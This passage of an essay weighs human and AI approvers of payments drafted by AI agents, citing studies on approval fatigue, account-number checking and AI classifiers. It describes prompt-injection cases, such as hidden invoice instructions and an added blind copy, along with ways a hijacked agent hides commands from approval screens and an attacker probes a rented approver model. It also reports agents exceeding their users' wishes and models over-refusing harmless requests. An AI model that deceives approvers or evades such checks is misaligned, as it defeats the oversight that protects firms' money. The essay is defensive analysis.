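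The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who click through quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the drop.

These rates may not apply directly to payments. A bookkeeper might do better than the testers, because a payee and an amount are easier to read than a shell command, and the testers had none of their own code or money at risk. But a forged account number looks like any other, whereas Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous.

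Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results a week before making auto mode the default for many customers. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured false alarms separately, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the system, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's employees.

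### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them click reflexively, but the rate alone can't establish that. If the bookkeeper receives 200 genuine proposals and one forged one, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them and a careless reviewer approves 100%, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so tool makers shouldn't read it as growing trust.

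Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, is more evident in what people do to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever is inside that script, but the prompt doesn't show the script's contents.

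For payments, automatic approval is the agent holding the credential again under another name.

### Checking an account number by eye

Some banks ask customers to confirm a transfer by text message. The customer enters the transfer on a computer, and the bank texts back the amount, the destination account and a code. The customer compares the details and types in the code. If malware on the computer has changed the account, the text will show the thief's account, because that is what the bank received.

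AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, tested whether users notice when an attack changes the destination account number. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports the results. When half the digits had changed, 21% of users failed to notice. When one digit out of eight had changed, the attack succeeded in 61% of the attacked transactions. The 2010 summary omits the number of participants, so it is hard to say how precise these percentages are.

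The first figure is probably the better guide to bank fraud, since a thief can't easily open an account that differs from the supplier's by one digit. A cryptocurrency thief, however, can generate addresses until one resembles the real one. Ivanov and Yan (2021), in *EthClipper*, describe malware that replaces an address copied to the clipboard. They note that many hardware-wallet users check only a few symbols of the address on the device, which an attacker can exploit.

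People approving an agent's drafts may do worse than the bank customers, because a customer has just typed the account number, while a bookkeeper checking the agent's draft is seeing it for the first time.

Wallet requests are even harder to check. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When signing, 78% checked the amount and 71% checked the recipient's address, but few looked at the expiry time or the network. People with these habits would approve the coffee permit, because its amount and recipient are both right.

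Qin and Duan showed 30 people eight simulated signing screens from the MetaMask wallet. Twelve said they would sign a phishing request. Thirteen said they would sign an ordinary request to spend tokens, and fourteen a normal login, so the participants barely distinguished the phishing request from the harmless ones. Twelve also said they would sign a request for unlimited spending, although the group rated it the riskiest of the eight.

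### Requests that mislead the reader

An agent can mislead an approver without saying anything false. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the invoice rows that the user said must not be sent.

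In one test, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen, with 20 volunteers per version. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, six of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
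| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The gain from the one-sentence summary is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point decline. The volunteers also had reason to stay alert because half the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas a bookkeeper might see one unsafe request a year.

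The amount of detail in an approval prompt matters because many real prompts show very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that the typical production prompt is a single-line raw command, which gives less information than any other common format.

A hijacked agent can lie outright more easily if it writes the approval text itself. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) catalogues the techniques, some of which are subtler than misstating the payee or the amount. An agent can hide a command behind 3,000 blank characters so that the dangerous part is pushed off the screen, or name a field so that it looks like one of the screen's own labels. Both tricks work even when the screen displays the real data, unless trusted code escapes odd characters and keeps the agent's labels separate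 from the screen's.

People rarely suspect an agent they are working with. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people complete realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. One travel agent, for instance, inflated a competitor's price to push a preferred vendor. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. Among people who had seen only a warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something. About three-quarters of participants had been confident beforehand that they could spot problems with AI, but only 2.7% could describe the attack correctly. Technical professionals did no better than others.

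These participants were using an agent's work, not approving payments, so 8.6% isn't a catch rate for an approval screen. The result still suggests that a general warning about AI mistakes would achieve little on one.

### The measured rates in the model

In the model, an attacker has a 10% chance of hijacking the agent in a year. Ignoring other routes to a loss, the chance of losing money that year is 10% times the share of bad proposals that the approver accepts.

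| Approver | Bad proposals passed | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Testers in Anthropic's study | 86.4% | 8.6% |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts | About 95% | 9.5% |
| Volunteers with a short description | 55.0% | 5.5% |
| Volunteers with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 2.4% |
| Bank customers, half the digits changed | 21% | 2.1% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| The value assumed earlier | 5% | 0.5% |

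This is an illustration, because nobody measured these people or this classifier on an agent's payment proposals. The tests in the table also differ too much to rank the results.

Still, the table weakens the earlier case for separation. With the signer and the shared cause included again, an agent that holds the credential has a 10.9% chance of losing money. A separate approver with the assumed 5% error rate lowered that to 1.7%, but one who performs like Anthropic's testers lowers it only to 9.7%. Taking the credential away from the agent gives someone the chance to reject a bad payment, but most of the benefit depends on whether that person rejects it.

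### An AI model as the approver

A classifier that stops 89% of bad commands and does not tire is an obvious candidate for approving payments. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current language models from nine companies as approvers, using 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. Each model received every request both in the agent's own words and on a card that trusted software had produced from the actual data.

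The models caught 30% of the attacks with the agent's description and 98% with the card, and every model did better with the card. In one attack, the user had asked the agent to email a report to a manager, and the hijacked agent added a blind copy to the attacker. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, but refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

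The card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they read the agent's description. In most of these cases, the models refused because the researchers had used dummy text such as "report placeholder" in place of a real report. Without those cases the rate would be about 2%. A detailed card gives the approver more grounds for refusal, so a strange-looking but genuine invoice reference may hold up a firm's payment.

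When the researchers asked each question three times, at a setting that adds randomness, each model gave the same answer every time on at least 91% of items. This consistency makes a model's error rate easier to measure than a tired person's. It also helps an attacker, because a proposal that gets past the model once will probably get past it again. An attacker who can rent the same model can test proposals on it until one is approved.

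### What the AI approver should read

An AI approver that reads an invoice also reads any text an attacker has hidden in it, so the same text can mislead both the agent that drafts the payment and the approver. Anthropic limits this risk by showing its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Software removes the web pages and files the agent read, along with everything the agent wrote to explain its actions. In Anthropic's tests, restoring this material made the classifier less accurate.

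With the timber invoice, this design would protect the approver from the white text but leave it with too little information. It would see the bookkeeper's request to pay the March invoice and a payment of $4,800 to an account ending in 9914, neither of which looks wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a particular item, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. If the approver also had the supplier's saved account number, an ordinary program could check it against the payment without any AI.

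Another option is to show the approver the agent's explanation but mark it as untrusted. In the 15-model test, removing a marked explanation from the card changed almost no decisions. But the test used a fixed set of explanations, and an attacker who kept rewriting the explanation might sway more decisions.

Anthropic paid a firm called Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several coding agents. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this doesn't show how much the classifier helped, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost every attack without it. The effect of an AI reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on that model succeeded 19.0% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. The reviewer therefore seems to have stopped about two-thirds of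 the attacks that would have succeeded, though Anthropic, which paid for the test, competes with OpenAI.

An early version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A payment approver could make the same mistake by treating "sort out the timber bill" as consent to a new account. Anthropic warned that auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and it still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

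### Mistakes that models share

If the drafting agent and the approver are both language models, they may get the same payments wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
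|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Buying the approver from another supplier therefore helps somewhat, but choosing the best model from each supplier reduces the benefit.

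Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. An AI approver could make the same mistake with a drafted payment. If two suppliers have similar names and the drafting agent picks the wrong one, an approver that would have made the same choice will approve the payment.

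These results come from exam questions given to models that are now old and that nobody was attacking. The percentages also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they can't be used as the model's shared-cause probability.

Anthropic's study offers rough evidence that the dangerous commands a classifier misses are also harder for people to catch. Auto mode's classifier allowed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers caught 6 of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their successes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

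The evidence an approver sees may matter more than which model it uses. When the agent forged its description of an action, none of the 15 models, which came from different companies, caught the forgery from that description, because the text contained no sign of it.

### Remedies, and the evidence for them

The best-supported remedy is to show the approver what the payment will do. The 15 models improved most from this, and Hossain's volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the fullest screen as with the short description. Qin and Duan tested a similar idea on 128 people, using a tool that translates wallet requests into plain language and flags risks. Those who used it identified risky requests more accurately than those with an ordinary wallet screen, and reported less mental effort. More detail takes longer to review. At the median speeds in Hossain's study, 200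 proposals would take 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the combined effect stated.

People missed altered digits in the text-message experiment, which gives strong indirect support for highlighting a changed payee. Alzomai and colleagues responded by proposing that the phone compare the account numbers. The customer would photograph the computer screen, and the phone would check the account number in the photo against the one in the bank's text. With 2010 technology, the phone read the photo correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. An approval system that already has the supplier record doesn't need a photo to make the comparison.

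The program will find the mismatch, but the bookkeeper still has to act on it. In Li's experiment, 8.6% of people noticed a problem after a single notice, 20% when a small reminder accompanied every answer, and 25% when an alert interrupted them and required a response. Even with that alert, three-quarters of people missed the attack. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60, so the differences need some caution. A specific warning, such as "this account differs from the one you paid last month", should work better than a general alert, though Li and colleagues didn't test one. The program could instead refuse to pay a changed account until somebody updates the supplier record through a separate process, which would not depend on the bookkeeper heeding a warning.

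Fewer prompts probably help, but less than one might hope. Limits set in advance can remove most routine requests, and the earlier example assumed this would cut the bookkeeper's error rate from 5% to 1%. Nothing measured so far supports a fivefold improvement. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, when they had seen few prompts, and 95% later on.

Asking for fewer approvals can also let a bad payment through unreviewed. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who grows more careless with each request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, and in 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Under the second policy, most successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The approver's growing carelessness was an assumption, and different assumptions changed which policy performed best.

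A hijacked agent can deliberately tire the approver by sending repeated requests. In the same simulations, this always worked when requests were unlimited. With one pending request at a time and a lockout after three refusals, it still worked 45% to 60% of the time. These limits are easy to add and worth having, but an inattentive approver may still approve a bad payment before the lockout.

A second reviewer helps if the two people check different things. Two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of bad proposals would together catch about 25% if their mistakes were unrelated. The figure is likely to be lower when both look at the same screen, and none of the Bybit signers caught the bad transaction. The second approver should therefore have separate knowledge of the payment. The employee who ordered the timber would know whether $4,800 is right, though probably not the supplier's account number.

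None of these experiments tested phone calls to a known number or deliberate delays, so the case for both rests on reasoning. A call gives the approver information that neither the agent nor the invoice can alter, which no improvement to the screen can do. But a busy bookkeeper may skip the call for the same reason she skips reading. The approval surface can make skipping harder by holding any payment to a new account until she records whom she spoke to, although she could still invent an answer.

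A delay helps only if someone checks the payment before it goes out. The firm can automatically tell the supplier, using the contact details it had before the change, that a payment is about to go to a new account. The supplier then has a day to object. This protects the firm even if its own approver wasn't paying attention, unless the attacker has also taken over the supplier's email, as he had in the timber case. The notice should therefore go by text message or post.

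A firm can measure its own approver's error rate instead of relying on other people's figures. In the opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky recommends a drill in which an agent presents a convincing purchase request and then quietly changes an important term, to see whether employees notice. The timber firm could plant a few proposals with altered account numbers each month, with the signer set to reject them whatever the bookkeeper decides. It could also test any AI approver it was considering on the same proposals. Even if the bookkeeper caught all of the first 20, her true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If she missed five, the firm would know that it needs a better screen, a stricter rule or a smaller balance in the account.
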